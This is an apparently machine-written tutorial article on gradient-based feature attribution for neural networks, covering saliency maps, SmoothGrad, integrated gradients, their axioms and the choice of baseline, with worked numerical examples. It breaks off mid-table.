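# Gradient-based attribution for neural networks and its combination with surrogate models

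## What a feature attribution is and what must be fixed first

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each part of an input, showing how much that part contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts, called features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a loan application. Feature attribution belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to account for the behaviour of models too complicated to read directly, usually neural networks. A neural network computes its output through layers of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps, often with millions of learned weights, and reading those weights one by one explains very little.

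*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. Sneezing and headache get positive numbers because they support the prediction, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative number because it counts against it. A doctor can compare that short list with what she knows about flu, which she can't do with the prediction alone.

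Such an attribution is local. It covers one prediction for one patient, and the same symptom may get a different number in another patient. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Epoxides, small rings of atoms that contain oxygen, generally make a compound more mutagenic, and they shifted the model's prediction in that direction in almost all the non-steroids that contained one. In almost all the steroids, the effect of the same ring was just below zero. Toxicologists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to the mutagenic effect of epoxides. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this exception.

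### Two routes to the numbers

A network is a function that maps input numbers to output numbers. The slope for an input feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly, and the gradient is the list of slopes for all the features. For the function 3x1 − 2x2, the gradient is (3, −2) everywhere; for a network, it varies from one input to the next. Training already computes gradients with the backward pass, which carries derivatives from the output back through the layers to find slopes with respect to the weights. Attribution keeps the weights fixed and computes the slopes with respect to all the input features in one backward pass.

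Why should slopes count as an explanation? Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, argue from the linear case. If a class score were a plain weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network's score S is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular image I it behaves approximately like one:

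S(I) ≈ w · I + b

where w is the gradient at that image and b is a constant.

The other route is to alter the input in many ways, record the network's outputs, and fit a simple model to them, called a surrogate. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum, and its coefficients serve as the attribution. Fitting it requires only the ability to query the original model, so the approach works as well for a random forest, or for a model on somebody else's server, as for a neural network. The analyst must decide which altered inputs to try and how much each should count, and that distribution is called the neighbourhood. *RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) sorts earlier local methods into these two groups. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts four, because it lists separately the methods that remove features and observe the output and the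 methods that pass the output score back through the layers by special rules.

In 2010, Baehrens and colleagues proposed in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to explain a single classification by the gradient of the class probability. Earlier related work included statistical sensitivity analysis and work from 2008 that compared predictions with and without a feature. Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to deep image networks in 2013, citing Baehrens and colleagues. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which fits a small linear model around one input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which accumulate the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which places LIME and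 five other methods in one family and singles out the Shapley value, a feature's marginal effect averaged over all the orders in which one could add the features.

"Combining" gradients with surrogates can mean several things. Most loosely, it means a software library that offers both kinds of method, as SHAP and Captum do, so that a user can run them on the same prediction and compare. It can also mean using gradients to estimate a surrogate's coefficients. Lundberg and Lee prepared the ground for this by treating any explanation as a small model in its own right:

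g(z) = φ0 + φ1z1 + … + φMzM

where zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φi is the feature's attribution. An analyst can find the φi by regression on many queries, or, for a neural network, estimate them faster by working backwards through the layers. Lastly, it can mean taking the gradient of a surrogate. Some classifiers output only a label and so have no useful slopes; Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth imitation to such a classifier and differentiated the imitation.

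### Four choices that come before any computation

A feature attribution splits one prediction into d scores, one for each input feature. Wang and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many ways to do this, so every method has to add a further constraint. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further and claim that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This disagreement is partly a real problem, but some of it involves no mistake, because the methods were measuring different things.

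The analyst must choose which output to explain. An image classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, and the patches that count as evidence for "dog" may not be the ones that count against "wolf". Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately for this reason. The analyst must also choose between the logit, which is the network's raw score for a class, and the probability, which the network computes from all the logits together. If two classes have logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 0.73. Lowering the second logit to 0 raises that probability to about 0.88, though the first class's own logit is unchanged. An attribution to the probability therefore mixes evidence for the class with evidence against its rivals, which may or may not be what the analyst wants. Simonyan and colleagues used logits, while Baehrens and colleagues used probabilities, as does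 LIME.

The features to be scored must also be chosen. A colour image gives the network three numbers per pixel, and a list of a hundred thousand scores is too long for a person to make sense of. Simonyan and colleagues keep one score per pixel, the largest absolute slope among the three colour channels, which discards the sign. Ribeiro and colleagues group similar neighbouring pixels into patches called super-pixels. For text, the features may be words or tokens, the fragments into which a language model splits its input. The choice of features limits what an attribution can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The model reacts to the tint of the whole picture, which a list of present or absent patches can't show.

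Defining "absent" causes the most trouble. A model that expects an age must get some age, so the analyst has to choose a stand-in value. A baseline is a reference input that supplies these values. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text, while LIME replaces missing image patches with grey. Lemhadri and colleagues note that tabular data may have no natural baseline. Analysts can also use a background set, a sample of inputs that serve together as baselines.

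The choice of baseline can change the attributions substantially. Sarpong and Commey take the function x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assign 1/2 to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), they assign 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. Both answers are correct, because x1 already has its final value in the second baseline and only x2 changes.

Correlated features raise a further difficulty. Suppose a table has columns for height and weight, and the analyst removes weight. She could replace it with the weight of anyone in the dataset, but then some inputs would pair heights and weights that rarely occur together. Or she could draw only on people of the same height, which keeps the inputs realistic but lets height carry information about weight. The first approach is called the interventional expectation and the second the observational expectation. Chen, Janizek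 and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. The better choice differed between their two test cases, credit risk and biological discovery.

The remaining choice is the size of the change. A gradient describes an infinitesimal change. A borrower whom a bank has turned down wants to know the effect of earning a few thousand more, and the slope at her present income may be a poor guide to that. A baseline sets the size implicitly, as the distance from the baseline to the input. LIME sets it with a width parameter that makes nearby samples count more than distant ones. Lemhadri and colleagues prefer that the user state it on the scale of the predictions. If the prediction is 13 and the user considers anything from 10 to 20 equivalent, the useful question is how far each feature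 would have to move to push the prediction out of that range. This seems the more natural question for many practical decisions.

### An example small enough to check by hand

Consider a model with two features:

f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a nonlinear step in a neural network that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The function f therefore grows with the sum of its features until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. f extends a one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2.

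Let the input be (2, 0.5) and the baseline (0, 0). At the baseline, the ReLU receives 1 and f is 0. At the input, the ReLU receives −1.5 and returns 0, so f is 1. The task is to divide this increase of 1 between the two features. If only x1 moves to its input value and x2 stays at its baseline, f rises to 1. If only x2 moves, f rises to 0.5. If both move, f is still 1. Half of the increase could therefore be attributed to either feature, and f does not determine which.

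Many methods are designed to satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions a1, …, ad sum to the output at the input x minus the output at the baseline x′.

a1 + … + ad = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness also goes by the names efficiency, conservation, summation-to-delta and local accuracy, with small differences of setting. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a sanity check on how the attributions add up, most useful when the output matters as a quantity, such as an insurance premium. The condition is weak. In the example it requires only that a1 + a2 = 1, which (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and even the absurd (5, −4) satisfy. It also makes the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. That difference is hard to interpret if the baseline's output has no particular meaning, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score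 near zero.

### Faithfulness, and the model as against the world

Faithfulness is how well an attribution predicts what the model does when the input changes. It differs from plausibility, which is how sensible the attribution looks to a person. A heat map that covers the dog in a photograph is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network was responding to the grass.

A complete attribution method isn't necessarily faithful. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that when a method is both complete and linear, a positive attribution does not, in general, imply that raising the feature raises the output. A method is linear if its attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. In the small example, a1 + a2 = 1, so at least one feature must have a positive attribution. Yet the function is flat at (2, 0.5), and raising either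 feature leaves the output at 1. The positive attribution describes the change from the baseline, and a user who reads it as the effect of raising the feature further will be wrong.

Something similar happens in real networks. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to the internal features of a language model and finds that the resulting ranking disagrees with the effects of intervening on those features. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.792 at recovering a sentiment signal that the experimenters had inserted, but only 0.520 and 0.509 at locating one that they had deleted. The results come from one model, one layer and one task, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings. Still, the asymmetry is a reason not to treat a low attribution as proof that a feature does nothing.

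Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only the model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on the word "Posting". That word occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The attribution correctly described the classifier and exposed a defect that was not apparent from its accuracy, but it would be wrong to read it as a claim about atheists. Baehrens and colleagues give the same caution about gradients, which explain a model that "may or may not capture the true situation".

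For this reason, causal language needs particular care. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) observes that anyone can change a model's input and rerun it, while facts about the outcome itself ordinarily require data from the world. What causes the model's output to change is therefore, in a sense, a causal question with a computable answer. Sarpong and Commey object to published applied work that goes further and treats the attribution as a measure of what matters in the underlying phenomenon. That step requires assumptions about how the data arose, which attribution methods don't supply. Suppose a lender's model gives income a large attribution. The lender can enter a higher income and rerun the model to see whether the score rises, but it needs evidence about borrowers to learn whether a higher income would make that borrower more likely to repay.

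## Gradient maps and how to smooth them

Suppose a classifier has labelled a photograph "gazelle" and an analyst wants to know which pixels mattered. She can make a plain gradient map of the photograph with one forward pass and one backward pass.

1. She chooses the output to explain, say the logit for "gazelle".
2. She runs the photograph forward through the network and keeps the values that each layer produces.
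3. She runs the backward pass from the chosen output to the pixels. A ReLU lets a slope through unchanged if the ReLU's own input was positive in the forward pass, and turns it into zero if that input was negative.
4. Each pixel now has three slopes, for red, green and blue. She keeps the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did, and colours the map accordingly.

Gradient maps can roughly locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where entrants had to draw a box around the object in each photograph. They trained their network only on class labels and used colour segmentation to turn its maps into boxes. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on boxes.

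Dropping the sign helps with some images but not others. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a white ball on a dark background has positive slopes and a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones, though both are equally good evidence for "ball". They got clearer maps from absolute values for ImageNet photographs, but the sign carried information for handwritten digits, which are always white in the dataset they used. They also cap the slopes at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

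### Gradient times input

A common variant multiplies each slope by the feature's own value:

ai = xi · ∂f/∂xi

The earlier function 3x1 − 2x2 has gradient (3, −2), so a unit change in x1 moves the output more than a unit change in x2. At the input (1, 4), gradient times input is (3, −8), so x2 accounts for more of the total, which is −5. The gradient is better for predicting the effect of a small change. To explain how the score came about, the product is more useful, and for a weighted sum it equals each feature's share exactly.

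That share is measured from zero, and in an image zero is usually an arbitrary colour. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. The products also tend to look sharper than the slopes, partly because a black-and-white edge in the photograph produces an edge in the map whether or not the slopes have one.

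### Which output to differentiate

A classifier turns its logits z into probabilities p with the softmax function:

pc = exp(zc) / Σk exp(zk)

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that the added number may depend on the input. Adding any function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image, but changes each logit gradient by the gradient of g. Someone could choose g so that every gazelle map shows a teapot, and no test of the classifier's predictions would detect it. They conclude that individual logit gradients "are meaningless on their own".

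Explaining an output in which g cancels solves this problem. In the earlier example, the two classes have logits 2 and 1, and the first class has a probability of 0.73. Feature A raises both logits by 5 per unit, and feature B raises only the first logit, by 1 per unit.

| Output explained | Gradient | Slope for A | Slope for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit z1 | ∇z1 | 5 | 1 |
| Logit difference z1 − z2 | ∇z1 − ∇z2 | 0 | 1 |
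| Log-probability log p1 | (1 − p1)(∇z1 − ∇z2) | 0 | 0.27 |
| Probability p1 | p1(1 − p1)(∇z1 − ∇z2) | 0 | 0.20 |

Feature A dominates the logit map although it has no effect on the classification. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, add that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities around an input but very different logit maps. They generally prefer probabilities, but their reservation is that the gradient nearly vanishes when the network is most confident. The factor p1(1 − p1) is 0.20 here, but it would be about 0.00005 if the logits were 10 apart. The same problem affects the log-probability. This matters little for a single map, because the colours can be rescaled, but in an average over several inputs the confident ones would contribute almost nothing.

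The logit difference avoids both problems, but with a thousand classes the analyst has to choose which rival class to subtract. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) considers subtracting the average of the other logits, the largest of them, or their log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. The last choice gives the log-odds of the class, log(pc / (1 − pc)). Its gradient points in the same direction as the probability's but lacks the vanishing factor, so it is a sensible default when no particular rival is of interest.

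Some experiments support contrasts of this kind. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) changed photographs very slightly along various gradients and tested them on nine pretrained image networks. Following the gradient of a class's logit raised that logit. Following the gradient of the difference between that logit and the runner-up's, or a probability-weighted average of all the rivals' logits, raised the class's probability and the network's accuracy. Subtracting the plain average of the rivals' logits had much the same effect as using the logit alone. In a bird classifier, the average-contrast maps also looked almost the same as the logit maps. This suggests that any component common to all the logits was small there, so the teapot example is possible but probably not typical of ordinary networks. When the two leading classes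 were similar species, their logit maps looked much alike, but their weighted-contrast maps were nearly complementary.

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to leave out the influence of rival classes when they generated images to typify a class, so they maximised the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit maps look sensible because the logit gradient may reflect what the network implicitly treats as typical images of the class. They tested this on an 18-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. Training that brought the network's implicit picture of the classes closer to the real images made the maps more structured and more explanatory, and training that pushed it away did the opposite. If they are right, a logit map for "gazelle" partly shows features the network treats as typical of gazelles, whether or not those features separate gazelles from other antelopes.

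People use gradients of both logits and probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient methods varied considerably between the two, and that logits were better for locating the relevant region. A gradient map is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know which output it explains.

### Saturation

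A gradient can also be zero for a feature that matters. In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) at the input (2, 0.5), the ReLU's input is negative, so its slope is zero and the gradient of f is (0, 0). Gradient times input is therefore also (0, 0), although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. This is called saturation. The features have raised the output to its maximum, so a small change in either one doesn't affect it.

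The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes. At (0.3, 0.5), below the point where f flattens, the gradient is (1, 1) and gradient times input is (0.3, 0.5), which adds up to the output of 0.8. The method fails at (2, 0.5) because it uses the slope at one point to account for a change over a distance. Using the logit instead of the probability avoids the vanishing gradients caused by softmax, but not those caused by a flat region inside the network.

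### Why the maps are noisy

Gradient maps of real photographs are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each small region of inputs where the same ReLUs are active, and jumps at the region's border. Deep networks have a great many such regions.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, examined this in networks that take a single number as input and have 200 ReLUs in each layer. They computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar slopes when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the slopes looked like white noise, so the slope at one input gave almost no information about the slope at the next.

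They also derived how quickly this happens. If each of two typical inputs activates half the ReLUs in every layer, and a quarter are active for both, then each layer halves the correlation between the two gradients. After L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline. With suitable normalisation, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, and at 100 layers it can still be between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the scaling.

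This analysis covers untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The analysis therefore can't establish by itself why the maps of trained networks are noisy. Smilkov and colleagues supply more direct evidence. They gradually changed a photograph's pixel values in a random direction, by too little for a human to see. The trained network classified the photograph correctly throughout, but the slopes for a single pixel still fluctuated sharply.

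### SmoothGrad

If slopes vary that quickly, an average over nearby inputs may be more informative than the value at one point. Simonyan and colleagues had already averaged ten maps from cropped and mirrored copies of each image. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, adds random noise instead:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σj ∇f(x + εj), with each εj drawn from N(0, σ²)

N(0, σ²) is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every feature. The method needs n backward passes instead of one. On photographs, a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, though the best level varied from image to image, and using more than 50 samples changed the map little. The method's inventors inspected 200 random images and judged the maps more coherent than plain gradients. They judged by eye because there was no ground truth to compare with. A coherent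 map isn't necessarily faithful to the network, so later work checks whether maps change when the network's weights are randomised.

The running example shows what the average contains. Both slopes of f are 1 wherever x1 + x2 is below 1, and 0 wherever the sum is above 1. SmoothGrad therefore gives each feature the fraction of noisy samples whose sum falls below 1. The sum at the input is 2.5, and the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√2, so over many samples each feature gets

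Φ(−1.5 / (σ√2))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With σ = 0.5 this is about 0.02, and with σ = 1.5 it is about 0.24. As σ grows further it approaches 0.5. The usual 50 samples are also too few for the smaller noise level: in about 43% of runs none of them would land on the slope, and the answer would be exactly (0, 0).

The gradient of f at (2, 0.5) is zero, and neither 0.02 nor 0.24 is a better estimate of it. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of f over noisy inputs, which gives the gradient of a different function, the average of f over those inputs. (For Gaussian noise, these averaged slopes are also the coefficients of a linear model fitted to the samples.) Each σ produces a different blurred version of f. With σ = 0.5, the noisy inputs stay fairly close to the actual one and nearly all lie on the flat part, while σ = 1.5 spreads them widely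 enough to reach the slope. The noise level sets the size of the change under study, so the analyst should choose it to suit her question, not to make the map look clean, and report it with the map.

Wide noise also produces inputs that can't occur. If x2 stood for an income, σ = 1.5 would make it negative in 37% of the samples. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that in images, some noisy pixels fall outside the valid range, and estimates that the resulting extra noise can make up as much as 12.62% of a SmoothGrad map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a version of SmoothGrad that keeps every noisy image within range.

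### What smoothing costs

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the speckle is meaningless variation or reflects how the network decides. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) take the second view in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They argue that the speckle appears because ReLU networks respond to fine detail, and that smoothing hides this sensitivity.

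They measure graininess by treating the map as an image and splitting it into spatial frequencies. Broad patches have low frequencies, and flicker from pixel to pixel has high ones. The expected frequency is the average frequency, weighted by the power at each one. To measure faithfulness, they define an explanation gap, the squared distance between the gradients of the network and its blurred version. The blurred version is usually not available in explicit form, so they substitute the change in expected frequency between the plain and smoothed maps. A plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

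The table gives the average expected frequency over 1,000 images, in the paper's scaled units. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and softplus is a smooth version of ReLU.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network with ReLU, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| The same network with softplus, Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet50 (50 layers, skip connections), ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 |
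| ViT-B16 (a vision transformer), ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 |

SmoothGrad removed about a quarter of the expected frequency in the small ReLU network and very little in the two large ones. The softplus network needed hardly any smoothing. Its plain maps were already less grainy than the SmoothGrad maps of the ReLU network, and they showed the network's own gradients. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed accuracy, 60% on Imagenette, to make the networks comparable. When they continued training until it levelled off, however, the smoother networks reached lower validation accuracy.

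The substitute for the explanation gap is a weak measure of faithfulness because it compares only how grainy two maps are. A map shifted sideways would score about the same as the original. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the map is right, although a large one does show that smoothing has changed it. ReLU's role is also less clear outside small convolutional networks. In vision transformers trained from scratch on Imagenette, the version with ReLU had slightly less grainy maps than the version with GELU, a smoother alternative, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

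## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

The function f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) increases from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (2, 0.5), but its gradient at the input is zero because f stops increasing once x1 + x2 reaches 1. Integrated gradients account for this increase by adding up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

Divide the line into m equal steps. In one step, feature i moves by (xi − x′i)/m. The output changes by roughly that distance times the feature's slope, summed over all the features, and each feature gets credit for its own term. Adding up the credits and letting m grow gives

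ai = (xi − x′i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where t is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. A feature's attribution is therefore the distance it moves times its average slope along the line.

In the example, the line passes through the points (2t, 0.5t), where the features sum to 2.5t. The sum reaches 1 at t = 0.4, so both slopes are 1 for the first 40% of the line and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.4, and the attributions are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

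The attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate Σi (xi − x′i) ∂f/∂xi. Integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives both the sum of the attributions and f(x) − f(x′), so the two are equal.

Kinks complicate this argument. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that completeness holds for any continuous function that has slopes almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 but has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness for functions with bounded steepness, which covers common networks, as long as the line from baseline to input doesn't run along a kink. The function max(x1, x2) breaks this condition at the input (1, 1)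 with baseline (0, 0), because its slopes in x1 and x2 don't exist anywhere on the line. Nearby inputs can then get very different attributions, with all the credit going to x1 at (1, 0.99) and to x2 at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, show that networks with ReLU or max steps can have such oversensitive attributions, while a smoothly varying gradient limits how fast attributions can change.

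### How many steps to take

Software replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues use the slope at the end of each step:

ai ≈ (xi − x′i) · (1/m) Σk ∂f/∂xi (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

With 10 steps, the slope in the example is 1 at t = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At t = 0.4 the line meets the kink, where we count the slope as 0. The estimated average slope is therefore 0.3 instead of 0.4, and the attributions (0.6, 0.15) add up to only 0.75. Using the middle of each step (0.05, 0.15 and so on) gives four slopes of 1 and a total of exactly 1. This exact total is partly luck, because the kink falls on the border between two steps. With 11 midpoint steps, the total is about 0.91.

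Completeness provides a check on this error that doesn't require knowing the true attributions.

1. Compute f(x) − f(x′) with two forward passes.
2. Compute the attributions with m steps and add them up.
3. If the total misses the difference by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5%, double m and repeat.

With right endpoints, the total in the example is off by 25% at 10 steps, 12.5% at 20 and 6.25% at 40. The procedure stops at 80 steps, where the error is about 3%. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

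The check can pass even when the attributions are wrong, because errors can cancel. For example, the correct attributions for min(0.4, x1) − min(0.4, x2) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline are 0.4 and −0.4, but ten right-endpoint steps give 0.3 and −0.3. Both pairs add up to the required zero. A useful second check is whether the individual attributions stop changing when m doubles.

Integrated gradients has helped researchers find defects in neural networks. In a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically. In a network that predicted what type of answer a question called for, the name "charles"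 counted as evidence for a yes/no question.

### The axioms, and whether they single out one method

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because every experimental test they could think of mixed up a misbehaving model, a misbehaving attribution method and the side effects of altering the data. Besides completeness and linearity, they proposed the following conditions:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. A feature that the function ignores gets zero.
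- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity condition when the function saturates. Integrated gradients satisfy all of these conditions wherever the integral is well behaved.

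But many other paths lead from the baseline to the input, and integrating along any of them also satisfies completeness. In the running example, moving x1 to its final value before x2 gives attributions of (1, 0), and moving x2 first gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line with two claims, both of which needed correcting. The first was that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the rule that ignored features get zero attribution. The second was that only the straight line preserves symmetry.

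The claim about path methods relied on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing a joint cost. In that setting, costs never fall when someone demands more, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature rises, so Lundstrom and colleagues conclude that the theorem doesn't apply to networks, and they give a path that reverses direction as a counterexample.

The running example shows how much such a path can distort the attributions. Suppose the path raises x1 to 1, raises x2 to 1, lowers x1 to 0, then lowers x2 to 0. Each lap around this square adds 1 to x1's attribution and subtracts 1 from x2's. After four laps, the path moves x1 to 2 and then x2 to 0.5. The result is (5, −4), the absurd split mentioned earlier, even though the method satisfies all four conditions.

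Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. The only attribution methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and zero attribution for ignored features are averages over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. The Shapley value is one such average, with one path for each order of the features.

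Paths that reverse are useful inside a network. As the input moves along a straight line, a neuron's value may rise and then fall. A method called conductance integrates along the path that the neurons' values follow to give each neuron an attribution. Lundstrom and colleagues removed neurons from a convolutional layer of a 152-layer image network, starting with those of highest average conductance, and accuracy dropped quickly. In a later, fully connected layer, the order of removal made little difference. According to the forum post *Interpretability*, researchers have more recently also applied integrated gradients to internal features.

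The symmetry claim fails because symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal values at both ends of it. The values differ at (2, 0.5), so the path can curve. Lerma and Lucas disprove the claim by constructing a method whose path is straight when the values match and usually curved when they differ, though they call the method artificial and see no reason to use it.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) supply the missing condition, which is that attributions must not change when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They rescale every feature so that its baseline value is 0 and its input value is 1. All the features then have equal values at both ends, so by symmetry they must change together along the path. Undoing the rescaling gives a straight line. The table lists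 this result and their three others. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the peer-reviewed version, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025).

| Conditions that leave only integrated gradients | What the distinctive condition requires |
|---|---|
| A single monotone path, symmetry, unit invariance | Changing a feature's unit leaves the attributions unchanged |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, unit invariance, proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features, and the baseline is zero, credit is proportional to their values |
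| Completeness, linearity, zero for ignored features, symmetric monotonicity | A feature whose slope is never greater than another's gets no more credit per unit of change |
| A rule for products of powers, continuity (smooth functions only) | Credit for a product of powers is proportional to the exponents |

In the running example, the function depends only on x1 + x2, so proportionality requires the credit to be split in the ratio 2 to 0.5, which gives (0.8, 0.2). This split is natural for investors who put money into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for the features of a model.

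Other cases also show that the axioms encode preferences. For x1^100 · x2 at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give x1 a share of 100/101, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, which determines the minimum, while the Shapley value again splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between those two answers "somewhat subjective". That seems right, and a uniqueness theorem can't settle the choice for someone who rejects one of its conditions. Wang and colleagues add that the usual axioms may not be enough to produce a useful explanation.

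### Compared with what?

Changing the baseline changes the attributions in the running example, as it did for x1 · x2 earlier. The table shows three baselines for the input (2, 0.5).

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |

In the second row, only x1 changes. In the third, x1 alone has already raised the output to its maximum, leaving no difference to explain.

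Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to contain no signal, as well as to give an output near zero. To show why the output alone isn't enough, they describe a photograph of a microscope with tiny, carefully designed changes that give it a score of zero for "elephant". With that baseline, the attributions for a photograph of an elephant could reflect peculiarities of the altered image. For text, they use a vector of zeros. It corresponds to no actual word, but they justify it by observing that training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero.

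With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels zero attribution, just as gradient times input does, because the factor xi − x′i is zero for them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows a map for a killer whale that leaves out the whale's black parts. A white baseline would leave out the white parts instead.

They also give a medical example, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient's reading is 0. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, although that reading would be fatal. Zero is a meaningful value for blood sugar, so it is a poor way to represent a missing one.

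Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternative baselines for images. The table also includes real images from the training set, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues proposed as baselines because solid black or white images are unlike the data a network has learned from.

| Baseline | How to make it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
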